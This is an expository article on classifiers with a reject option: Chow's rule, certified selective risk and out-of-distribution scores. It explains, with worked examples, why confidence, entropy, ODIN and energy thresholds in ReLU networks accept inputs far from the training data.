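# Reject options in classifiers for out-of-distribution inputs, and why they fail for ReLU networks

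## How a classifier with a reject option decides when to abstain

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog". An ordinary classifier always names a class, even when the input belongs to none of those on the list. A reject option is a rule that lets the classifier decline to answer, which is called abstaining. Classification with a reject option is also called selective classification. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and Chow (1970) gave the field its central result in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which derived an optimum rejection rule and the relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

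Abstention is useful when a person or another system can take over. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives two examples: a diagnosis system that passes a doubtful input to a human doctor, and a self-driving car that falls back on redundant sensors. The paper also proves that the most common reject rule fails for a very large family of neural networks. As an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction, the network becomes almost certain of one class, so the rule accepts inputs it should reject.

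### From pixels to a confidence

Suppose a clinic uses a neural network to sort photographs of skin marks into mole, wart and melanoma. The network passes the pixel values through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result $t$. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is $\max(0,t)$, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a similar function made of straight pieces, such as the "leaky" version, which shrinks negative values instead of turning them into zero. The last hidden layer produces a vector of features called the embedding. A final round of weighted sums turns the embedding into one raw score, or logit, per class.

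Softmax then turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. If the skin network produces logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax yields about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the answer is "mole" with confidence 0.936. Logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1 also give "mole", but with confidence 0.465. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all of them changes nothing. The logit gap, the highest logit minus the second-highest, is 3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A large gap guarantees high confidence, since with $K$ classes the confidence is at least $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-\text{gap}})$. Multiplying the logits does change the confidence. Doubling 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from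 0.936 to 0.997.

Under the usual reject rule, a classifier answers when its confidence is at or above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Deployed vision models still work this way, according to Shin and Kim (2026) in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, who describe systems that accept confident predictions automatically. They call this confidence the maximum softmax probability and treat it as the standard score. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) with making it the baseline for detecting both the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the distribution of the training data.

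A photograph of a carpet is an OOD input for the skin network. The network still computes three logits for it, and softmax turns them into three numbers that sum to one, because there is no output for "none of these". Far-away inputs are an extreme kind of OOD input. We can make one by treating pixel values as coordinates and moving a very long way from some point in a fixed direction.

### Chow's rule

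Chow's rule follows from comparing two prices. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and a rejection cost $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Fix an input $x$ and write $p_k(x)$ for the true probability that an input with exactly this appearance belongs to class $k$. Answering "$k$" is wrong with probability $1-p_k(x)$, so that is its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, with expected cost $1-p_{\max}(x)$. Rejecting costs $c$ regardless. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

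$$1-p_{\max}(x) \le c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_{\max}(x) \ge 1-c.$$

The overall expected loss of a rule is the average of its expected loss at each input, taken over all inputs that arrive. A rule that picks the option with the lower expected loss at every input therefore has the lowest possible overall expected loss.

With $c = 0.1$ the clinic regards one wrong answer as being as bad as ten referrals to a dermatologist, and the threshold is 0.9. Three photographs come in:

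| Photograph | True probability of mole, wart, melanoma | Expected cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | answer "mole" |
| B | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | reject |
| C | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | reject |

The classifier sends photograph B to the dermatologist even though "mole" would probably have been right. The three decisions together have an expected loss of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for rejecting everything and 0.78 for answering everything. If the loss for rejecting is high enough, the classifier never rejects. With two classes, this happens when that loss is above 0.5, because the more probable class always has probability at least one half.

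The rule also applies when some errors are worse than others, as they would be in a clinic. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any table of losses. The classifier computes the expected loss of the best available answer at $x$, called the conditional risk $r(x)$, and rejects $x$ when $r(x)$ exceeds the loss assigned to rejection. If calling a melanoma a mole has a loss of 20 instead of 1, the answer "mole" for photograph A has an expected loss of $0.02 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.22$. The other two answers have higher expected losses, and 0.22 exceeds the loss for rejection, so the classifier rejects A.

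In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe an older version for two classes, based on a function $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class, −1 or +1. Their classifier reports the sign if $|f(x)|$ is larger than a threshold $\delta$ and abstains otherwise. Their motive was also medical, because a wrong tumour diagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable one takes expertise. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of class +1 and $d$ is the rejection cost, the best possible rule is again Chow's rule, which answers −1 when $\eta(x) < d$, answers +1 when $\eta(x) > 1-d$ and rejects in between.

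Counting errors and rejections directly gives a discontinuous loss, which is hard to minimise. To make training easier, Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced the count with a convex, piecewise linear loss. Let $z$ be the score multiplied by the correct label, so $z$ is negative for a wrong answer. The loss is zero for $z \ge 1$, $1-z$ between 0 and 1, and $1-az$ below zero, with $a = (1-d)/d$. At $d = 0.1$ the slope $a$ is 9, so the loss grows nine times as fast below zero as it does between 1 and 0. They proved that the function with the smallest expected loss takes the value −1, 0 or +1 exactly where the best rule answers −1, rejects or answers +1. A score close to zero therefore indicates that the two classes overlap at that input. Under the margin rule, the classifier answers whenever the score is large, whether positive or negative, regardless of what made it large.

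### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead of the cost

Many users cannot name a price for rejection. Franc and colleagues point out that the harm of an error and the cost of a referral may not even come in the same units. Two other quantities are easier to talk about. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers:

$$\text{coverage} = E[A], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[A\,L]}{E[A]},$$

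where $A$ is 1 for an answered input and 0 for a rejected one, and $L$ is the loss, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.02. A user can then set a ceiling on selective risk and ask for the largest coverage, which is the bounded-risk version of the problem (Franc and colleagues call it bounded improvement), or set a floor under coverage and ask for the smallest selective risk, which is the bounded-coverage version.

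Franc and colleagues proved that both versions have the same optimal rule as Chow's cost-based version, except for the value of the threshold. The classifier picks the class with the lowest expected loss, then answers if the conditional risk is below the threshold and rejects if it is above. If a rule instead answered some higher-risk inputs while rejecting equally common lower-risk ones, swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing coverage.

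Suppose the three photographs are equally common and every error again has a loss of 1. Their conditional risks are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.60. For a coverage of one half, the best rule always answers A, answers B half the time at random and never answers C, which gives a selective risk of 0.07. For a ceiling of 0.05 on selective risk, it always answers A and answers B one time in five, which gives a coverage of 0.4. The rule needs randomness only because so many inputs here share exactly the same risk; with continuous inputs it usually doesn't. In the second case, the rule sometimes answers an input with a risk of 0.15 because the ceiling applies to the average over answered inputs, so a certified selective risk of 5% does not guarantee that the risk for any one patient is at most 5%.

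The swap argument uses only the order of the inputs by risk, so a score with the wrong numerical values can still give an optimal rule if it ranks inputs correctly and the threshold comes from experiment.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing the confidence threshold of an already trained network, using $m$ labelled examples held out from training. The user sets a target for the selective risk, which is the error rate on accepted inputs, say 2%, and a small probability $\delta$ that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail. The procedure sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the count to compute an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk. If $b$ is below the target, it tries a lower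 threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. This binary search ends after about $\log_2 m$ steps.

The limit $b$ is the error rate at which a binomial distribution gives probability exactly $\delta$ to seeing at most the observed number of errors. If 1,000 accepted examples contain no errors, $b$ satisfies $(1-b)^{1000} = \delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$, this gives $b \approx 0.0069$, so 1,000 correct answers in a row are only enough to certify an error rate below 0.7%. Because the search looks at several thresholds, Geifman and El-Yaniv divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. With 5,000 held-out examples there are 13 steps, and the limit for 1,000 accepted examples with no errors rises to about 0.0094.

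They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that had an error rate of about 6.5% without abstaining. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta = 0.001$. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the check images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 2%, it answered 84.7% with 1.49% errors, and for 5%, it answered 96.0% with 4.86% errors. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they could guarantee a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

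The guarantee holds for any score, provided that the held-out examples and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. A useless score reduces coverage or leaves the certified limit far above the target, but it does not invalidate the guarantee.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, note that a classifier can meet almost any risk target by abstaining on almost every input. They therefore bound selective risk from above and coverage from below at the same time, along with a measure of usefulness that penalizes each abstention. Their method splits the data into three parts. The first trains the network and its acceptance score, the second fixes the candidate thresholds and the user's targets, and the third is used only once, to certify the candidates. If no candidate passes, the method reports that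 the targets are infeasible. Yu and Liu still assume independent draws from a single distribution and expressly make no claim of robustness when the distribution shifts.

Another common way to choose a threshold in work on OOD inputs is to let a fixed share of familiar data pass. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) use 95% in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. They point out that nobody can set Chow's optimal threshold without access to the distribution of future inputs. A 95% threshold fixes how often the classifier refers familiar cases to the doctor, but not how many unfamiliar cases it accepts.

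### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for skin photographs may have reason to reject an image because moles and early melanomas sometimes look the same, or because the image shows something other than skin, such as a carpet. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same terms. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the classes overlap, so that even unlimited training data would leave the answer uncertain. Hendrickx and colleagues also include regions where the chosen type of model is too simple to fit the true pattern. Novelty rejection covers inputs unlike anything in the training set. These can appear because a sensor breaks, the population gradually changes, someone attacks the system, or simply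 because no training set contains everything.

Chow's rule is meant for inputs that are ambiguous between known classes. Its optimality proof averages over inputs and assumes they come from the known distribution. An input with probability zero under that distribution contributes nothing to the average, so the rule could do anything with it and remain optimal. The carpet raises a worse problem, because the rule compares $1-c$ with the true probability of the most likely class, and a carpet has no true probability of being a mole rather than a wart.

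*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives a related example in which the target is a number. The inputs $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The noise in the target has variance $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, which is smallest at $x = -8$. With squared error as the loss, the conditional risk equals this variance. If a rejection costs 1, the classical rule answers when $x$ lies between about −12.7 and −3.3 and rejects everywhere else, so it answers for fewer than one input in a thousand. This is reasonable if the distribution is known, because the target is easier to predict in that region. But if a model is trained on ten examples, the number used in the paper's illustrations, its training data almost certainly includes none from that region. The classical rule has no term for how common an input is, so it can't account for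 how much data supports the prediction. Franc and Paplham propose rejecting when the expected extra loss relative to a predictor with full knowledge exceeds a set cost.

Chow's proof also assumes that the distribution is known, but in practice classifiers use the softmax output in place of the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. More recently, Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, proved that a threshold on softmax confidence is optimal if, at every input, the confidence equals the probability that the network's answer is right. Under the same condition, a threshold on the logit gap is also optimal, provided that the classes below the top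 two receive very little of the softmax total.

That condition is much stronger than calibration in the everyday sense, which only requires that about 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 be right. A network that is right 80% of the time and has confidence 0.8 on every input is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) analyzes where selective classifiers lose accuracy and also concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

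Using a confidence threshold against OOD inputs therefore requires an extra assumption, that confidence falls as inputs get further from the training data. Neither Chow's derivation nor the held-out guarantees establish this. The assumption is a natural one, and Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the data "a minimal requirement for any classifier". Hendrickx and colleagues are inconsistent about it in their survey. They write in one place that a relatively low top score indicates a novel example, but elsewhere they class standard neural networks among the models that learn only how labels depend on inputs, carry no information about how common an input is, and so cannot support novelty rejection. The second statement seems sounder, because training pushes the softmax output towards the right labels at the training examples and puts no direct constraint on it elsewhere.

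The survey also describes a practice that conflicts with the margin rule. A support vector machine scores an input by its distance from the boundary between two classes. Some researchers treat a very small distance as a sign that the input is ambiguous and an unusually large one as a sign that it is novel. Under Bartlett and Wegkamp's rule, the classifier would be least likely to reject the inputs farthest from the boundary.

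### Measuring how well a score catches OOD inputs

Researchers test how well a score separates familiar inputs from OOD inputs by computing it on a test set of each. They usually report two metrics. FPR95, where FPR stands for false positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank OOD inputs above familiar ones.

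Suppose a classifier that diagnoses skin conditions is tested on twenty familiar skin photographs and four photographs of carpets. Ten skin photographs have confidence 0.99, five have 0.90, four have 0.70 and one has 0.50. The carpets have confidences 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.70 accepts nineteen of the skin photographs, which is 95%, and two of the four carpets, so FPR95 is 0.5. AUROC is the fraction of skin and carpet pairs in which the skin photograph has the higher confidence. Ten skin photographs have higher confidence than the first carpet, 15 than the second, 19 than the third and all 20 than the last. That makes 64 pairs out of 80, an AUROC of 0.80. This AUROC can look good even though the classifier diagnoses half the carpets at the 0.70 threshold.

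Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The AUROC was 0.850 and the FPR95 was 0.783, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. If a tenth of the inputs to such a system were house numbers, about 8% of the answers it gave at that threshold would be for house numbers, and all of them would be wrong because CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers. A guarantee of 1% selective risk based on CIFAR-10 images would not protect against this, because it assumes that the input distribution doesn't change.

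Neither number measures whether the answers on familiar inputs are correct, and a score can be good at detecting OOD inputs but poor at identifying wrong answers, or the reverse. Shin and Kim report that scores designed for OOD detection consistently do worse than plain confidence at ranking a network's right answers above its wrong ones. Confidence also has a weakness, which they attribute to its being a single number. In a network with a 768-number embedding, small changes along 767 of the 768 independent directions leave confidence unchanged to a first approximation.

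A classifier also may not need to reject every OOD input. Heng and Soh distinguish changes in appearance, such as paintings of cats shown to a network trained on photographs of cats, from classes the network has never seen. A painted cat still has a correct label, and Müller and colleagues argue for accepting such inputs whenever the classifier is likely to be competent on them. An image of a carpet given to a skin clinic's classifier, or an input moved a million units along some direction in pixel space, has no correct label, so abstaining is the only correct response.

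FPR95 and AUROC also depend on which OOD images the researcher collected. A low FPR95 on images of house numbers is evidence about how well the classifier rejects those images, and perhaps similar ones. No finite collection is enough to test far-away inputs, because the limit of the confidence as the distance from the training data grows without bound depends on the form of the function the network computes.

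## Why a confidence threshold accepts inputs far from the training data

A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function, and some of its linear regions extend to infinity. Hein and colleagues used this fact to prove that confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit.

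### Finitely many linear regions

A hidden unit in the first layer computes $\max(0, \langle w,x\rangle + b)$, where $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the sum of the input values $x$ weighted by $w$, and $b$ is the unit's constant. The unit is off, with output zero, on one side of a flat boundary and on everywhere else. Suppose we fix which of the network's hidden units are on. The maximum operations then drop out and only weighted sums and constants remain, so the logits reduce to

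$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

A function of this form is affine. The matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class $k$, and $a$ holds one constant per class. For a network with $L$ hidden layers,

$$V = W^{(L+1)}\,\Sigma^{(L)}\,W^{(L)} \cdots \Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)},$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $\Sigma^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.

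The inputs that share one on-off pattern make up a linear region. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ such regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. It is convex because each unit confines it to one side of a flat boundary.

The same description fits many image classifiers. Leaky ReLU units replace each 0 in $\Sigma^{(l)}$ with a small positive number. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are weighted sums, and max pooling only adds more flat boundaries. Batch normalisation rescales each feature, but a trained network does this with fixed numbers, so the description still holds. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on inputs arbitrarily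 far away.

### The steepest logit wins

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues first prove a lemma that every such ray eventually enters a linear region and never leaves it. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can only change region finitely often.

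In the last region, the logit of class $k$ is a straight line in $\alpha$:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = s_k\,\alpha + a_k, \qquad s_k = \langle v_k, x\rangle.$$

Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope, and suppose for now that no other class ties with it. Its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{(a_l-a_{k^*})-(s_{k^*}-s_l)\alpha}}.$$

Every difference $s_{k^*}-s_l$ is positive, so every exponent falls towards minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows. The sum vanishes and the probability tends to 1.

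Classes $k$ and $l$ tie only if $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. If rows $v_k$ and $v_l$ differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation lie on a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all the hyperplanes together also have zero volume. This is why the theorem holds for "almost any" $x$ and requires only that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows.

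The formula also gives a distance. Suppose the winning slope exceeds every other slope by at least $\delta$, and no other class's constant exceeds $a_{k^*}$ by more than $b$. Once the ray is in its last region, the confidence is at least $1-\epsilon$ whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\delta}\left(b + \log\frac{(K-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\right),$$

with $K$ the number of classes. A direction in which two classes nearly tie has a small $\delta$, so the input may have to travel a very long way.

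*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds the converse, that confidence can tend to 1 far from the data only if the winning logit's lead over every other logit grows without bound. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) connects the theorem to a result by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions because they become linear along any direction from the origin.

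The theorem also holds for starting points other than the origin, since moving the starting point only changes the constants in the first layer. However, it requires an unbounded input space. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha x$ falls outside that range when $\alpha$ is large. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, though they also got very high confidence from networks by scaling up noise images.

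Other inputs, such as time, have no such ceiling. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) use a network that takes a brain scan and a time and predicts whether a person is cognitively normal, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. The training data come from 2005 to 2008 and the latest test data from 2023 to 2025, so the test dates fall outside the training range even though the scans may resemble those in the training data. Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to cases in which only some of the inputs grow. The fixed inputs contribute a constant to each unit in the first layer, which can be added to $b$. They report that predictions already reach the limiting behavior a few years beyond the training data.

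Their corollary needs a slightly stronger condition than the one they state. They assume, as in the original theorem, that the rows of $V$ differ, but rows can differ in the scan columns alone. For example, if $m$ is a number computed from the scan, a two-class network with logits $m$ and $-m$ satisfies the stated condition, yet its confidence is the same for every date. The proof works if the rows differ in the columns for the inputs that grow, which is probably true of most trained networks that use the date at all.

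### A network with one input

Consider a network with a single input $x$, three classes and training data between −2 and 2. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x-1),$$

and its logits are $A = 2h_1 - h_2$, $B = 2h_2 - h_1$ and $C = 1$. Both units are off between −1 and 1. To the right of 1 only $h_1$ is on, and to the left of −1 only $h_2$ is, so there are three linear regions. The network answers $C$ between −1.5 and 1.5, $A$ to the right and $B$ to the left.

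At $x=0$ the logits of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 0, 0 and 1, which gives a confidence of about 0.58. Confidence drops to 0.45 at $x=1.5$, where $A$ and $C$ tie. At $x=2$ the logits are 2, −1 and 1 and the confidence is 0.71. At $x=5$, well outside the data, they are 8, −4 and 1 and the confidence is 0.999. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects every familiar input and accepts everything beyond about 2.6 in either direction. (The distance formula, with $\delta=2$ and $b=3$, guarantees this from about 2.9.)

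Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this. The confidence only rises beyond $x=1.5$, so any threshold low enough to accept $x=2$ also accepts every larger input.

Real classifiers are usually much more confident on their training data than this one. If we multiply all three logits by 10, the confidence is above 0.999 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects only a strip about 0.2 wide around each of the two class boundaries. The reject option handles these ambiguous inputs correctly, and a test on held-out data similar to the training data would reveal no problem. But the classifier would still answer $A$ at $x = 1{,}000$ with near certainty.

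### Which reject rules fail

Hein and colleagues write that a reject option "will not help to detect" inputs far from the training data, citing Bartlett and Wegkamp for the kind of reject option they mean. Their proof covers every rule that accepts an input whenever the gap between its two largest logits is large enough. A confidence threshold is such a rule, because a large gap guarantees high confidence. With ten classes, a gap of 4.4 guarantees that confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.9.

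As an input moves away from the training data, confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1, whether the user derives the threshold from the loss assigned to a rejection in Chow's rule, tunes it on held-out data with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, or sets a separate one for each class. The classifier also stops rejecting when some errors have larger losses than others. As the probability of one class tends to 1, the estimated expected loss of predicting that class tends to zero and so falls below any positive loss assigned to a rejection.

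Bartlett and Wegkamp's margin rule accepts an input when $|f(x)|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, which they take to be below 1. In a ReLU network, $f$ is eventually linear along a ray leading away from the training data, so unless its slope there is exactly zero, $|f|$ grows past $\delta$ and the rule accepts the input. This failure comes from the network, because the same rule can abstain far from the data when used with Bartlett and Wegkamp's own classifier, which adds up similarities between the new input and the training examples. If the similarity measure fades with distance, as a Gaussian does, $f$ tends to zero and the rule abstains.

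Entropy is another common score. It measures how evenly the softmax output spreads over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A classifier with an entropy threshold abstains when the entropy $H$ of its softmax output is high, but far from the training data $H$ falls. The threshold is usually justified, as in the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), by the fact that an OOD input can flatten the softmax output, which raises $H$. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) note in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that if one probability tends to 1, the entropy tends to 0, and entropy is also low on familiar inputs. In the one-input network, $H$ falls from 0.98 at $x=0$ to 0.71 at $x=2$ and 0.01 at $x=5$.

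Newer scores can have the same problem. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the highest logit and all the others, because OOD inputs tend to produce flatter logits. This score grows linearly as the input moves away from the training data, so a classifier that accepts high scores accepts far-away inputs. *CORE* (2026) points out that no logit-based score can detect an OOD input that produces confident logits. It also found these scores more consistent across network architectures than any other kind it tested, which may help explain why they remain in use.

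### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence everywhere, but the steepest logit stays the steepest, so confidence still tends to 1, only farther out. In the one-input network, $T=10$ moves the point at which confidence reaches 0.9 from about 2.6 to about 13.6, and $T=1{,}000$ moves it to about 1,230.

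This delay is partly illusory, because confidence on familiar inputs drops too. At $T=10$ it lies between 0.35 and 0.38 for all inputs between −2 and 2, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject all of them and the user would have to choose a much lower one. At every temperature, confidence rises steadily beyond $x=1.5$, so any threshold that accepts $x=2$ also accepts every larger input.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined temperature scaling with a small change to the input. Their method, ODIN, works in three steps:

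1. It computes the softmax output at a high temperature, often $T=1{,}000$.
2. It shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, at most 0.004 in their experiments, in whichever direction raises the highest softmax probability.
3. It runs the network on the changed image and accepts the image if the new highest probability is above a threshold.

The shift helps because familiar images tend to gain more from it than OOD images. The high temperature changes what the score measures. Liang and colleagues show that for a large $T$ the highest softmax probability is roughly

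$$\frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \left(f_{\max} - f_i\right)},$$

so it ranks images almost entirely by the average gap between the top logit and the rest. That is the quantity LogitGap uses.

On ordinary photographs, ODIN was a large improvement over plain confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped photographs from another collection, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The reduction was proportionally smaller in harder cases. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on resized photographs, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of those classes and used the other 20 as OOD images, it fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each OOD collection, although they report that the choice of collection made little difference.

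ODIN's temperature scaling and input shift don't help far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that the shift even moves the input towards higher confidence, but its direction doesn't matter. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can change a ReLU network's logits only by a limited amount, while the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. For any fixed $T$ and $\varepsilon$, ODIN's score therefore tends to 1.

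### The maximum logit and the energy score

Confidence, entropy and ODIN depend only on differences between logits. Two other popular scores also depend on their absolute level. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, simply used the highest logit and accepted an image when it was high. They found that this beat earlier methods on all of their large-scale tasks, which involved high-resolution images and hundreds of classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy

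$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

and accept an input when $-E(x)$ is above a threshold. The negative energy is a smooth approximation of the maximum logit, as *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. It is never below the maximum logit and never more than $T\log K$ above it, so far from the data the two scores go the same way.

Confidence tends to 1 whether the largest logit slope is positive or negative, but the behavior of the two scores depends on its sign. If it is positive, both scores rise without limit and the classifier accepts the input. If it is negative, every logit falls, both scores fall without limit, and the classifier abstains.

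We can't determine which case applies from the softmax output alone. If we subtract $3h_1+3h_2$ from all three logits of the one-input network, the differences between logits stay the same, so every softmax probability and the training loss do too. But to the right of 1.5 the highest logit is now $-h_1$, which falls as $x$ grows.

| Input $x$ | Confidence | Confidence at $T=10$ | Maximum logit | Negative energy ($T=1$) | Maximum logit after subtraction |
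|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.80 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 2 | 2.35 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.56 | 8 | 8.00 | −4 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 38 | 38.00 | −19 |

A threshold of −1 on the maximum logit accepts exactly the inputs between −2 and 2 for the changed network. Any threshold that accepts the familiar inputs for the original network also accepts all the others.

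Ordinary training probably makes the bad case more common. For each training example, gradient descent changes the last-layer weights of class $k$ in proportion to $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These changes sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks all weights and so pulls that sum towards zero. If the sum is zero, the slopes of the logits average to zero along every ray, and the largest slope must be positive unless all of them are zero. The maximum logit and the negative energy then rise without limit in almost every direction. Without weight decay, the random starting weights could still make the largest slope negative in some directions.

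Liu and colleagues present energy as less prone to overconfidence than softmax, and their results on ordinary images support this. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, although AUROC got slightly worse on two of the six. In one of their examples, an in-distribution image and a photograph of a house number have nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

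"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so a high $-E(x)$ indicates a common kind of input. This can't be true everywhere if the largest logit slope is positive over a whole range of directions. In those directions $e^{-E(x)}$ grows exponentially with distance, so its integral over the input space is infinite and no rescaling can make it a probability density.

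### When the theorem's condition fails

The theorem requires that no region's matrix have two identical rows, which is stricter than the proof needs. Its conclusion fails only where two or more classes tie for the steepest slope in a region that extends to infinity. Identical rows are harmless in other regions, or when another class has a steeper slope. Vernekar and colleagues illustrate the failure with a one-input, three-class network in which two logits rise in parallel for large inputs. The gap between them stays constant, so the confidence tends to a limit below 1. That limit is still at least 0.9 if two logits tie for steepest and their constants differ by 2.2 or more.

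Hein and colleagues consider identical rows "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Vernekar and colleagues think it highly unlikely that every unbounded region has a tie, because nothing in training enforces one. Neither paper discusses a simple case where every hidden unit outputs zero over a whole cone of directions, which makes the condition fail throughout that cone.

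Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n \le d$ units, whose weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are linearly independent. Then some direction $u$ satisfies $\langle w_i,u\rangle = -1$ for all $i$. Along the ray $\alpha u$, unit $i$ receives $-\alpha + b_i$, so every unit is off once $\alpha$ exceeds the largest $b_i$. Small changes to $u$ keep all the inner products negative, so the units also turn off far enough along every ray in a cone around $u$. There, $V$ is zero, so all its rows are identical, and the logits equal the last layer's biases, so the confidence no longer changes with distance.

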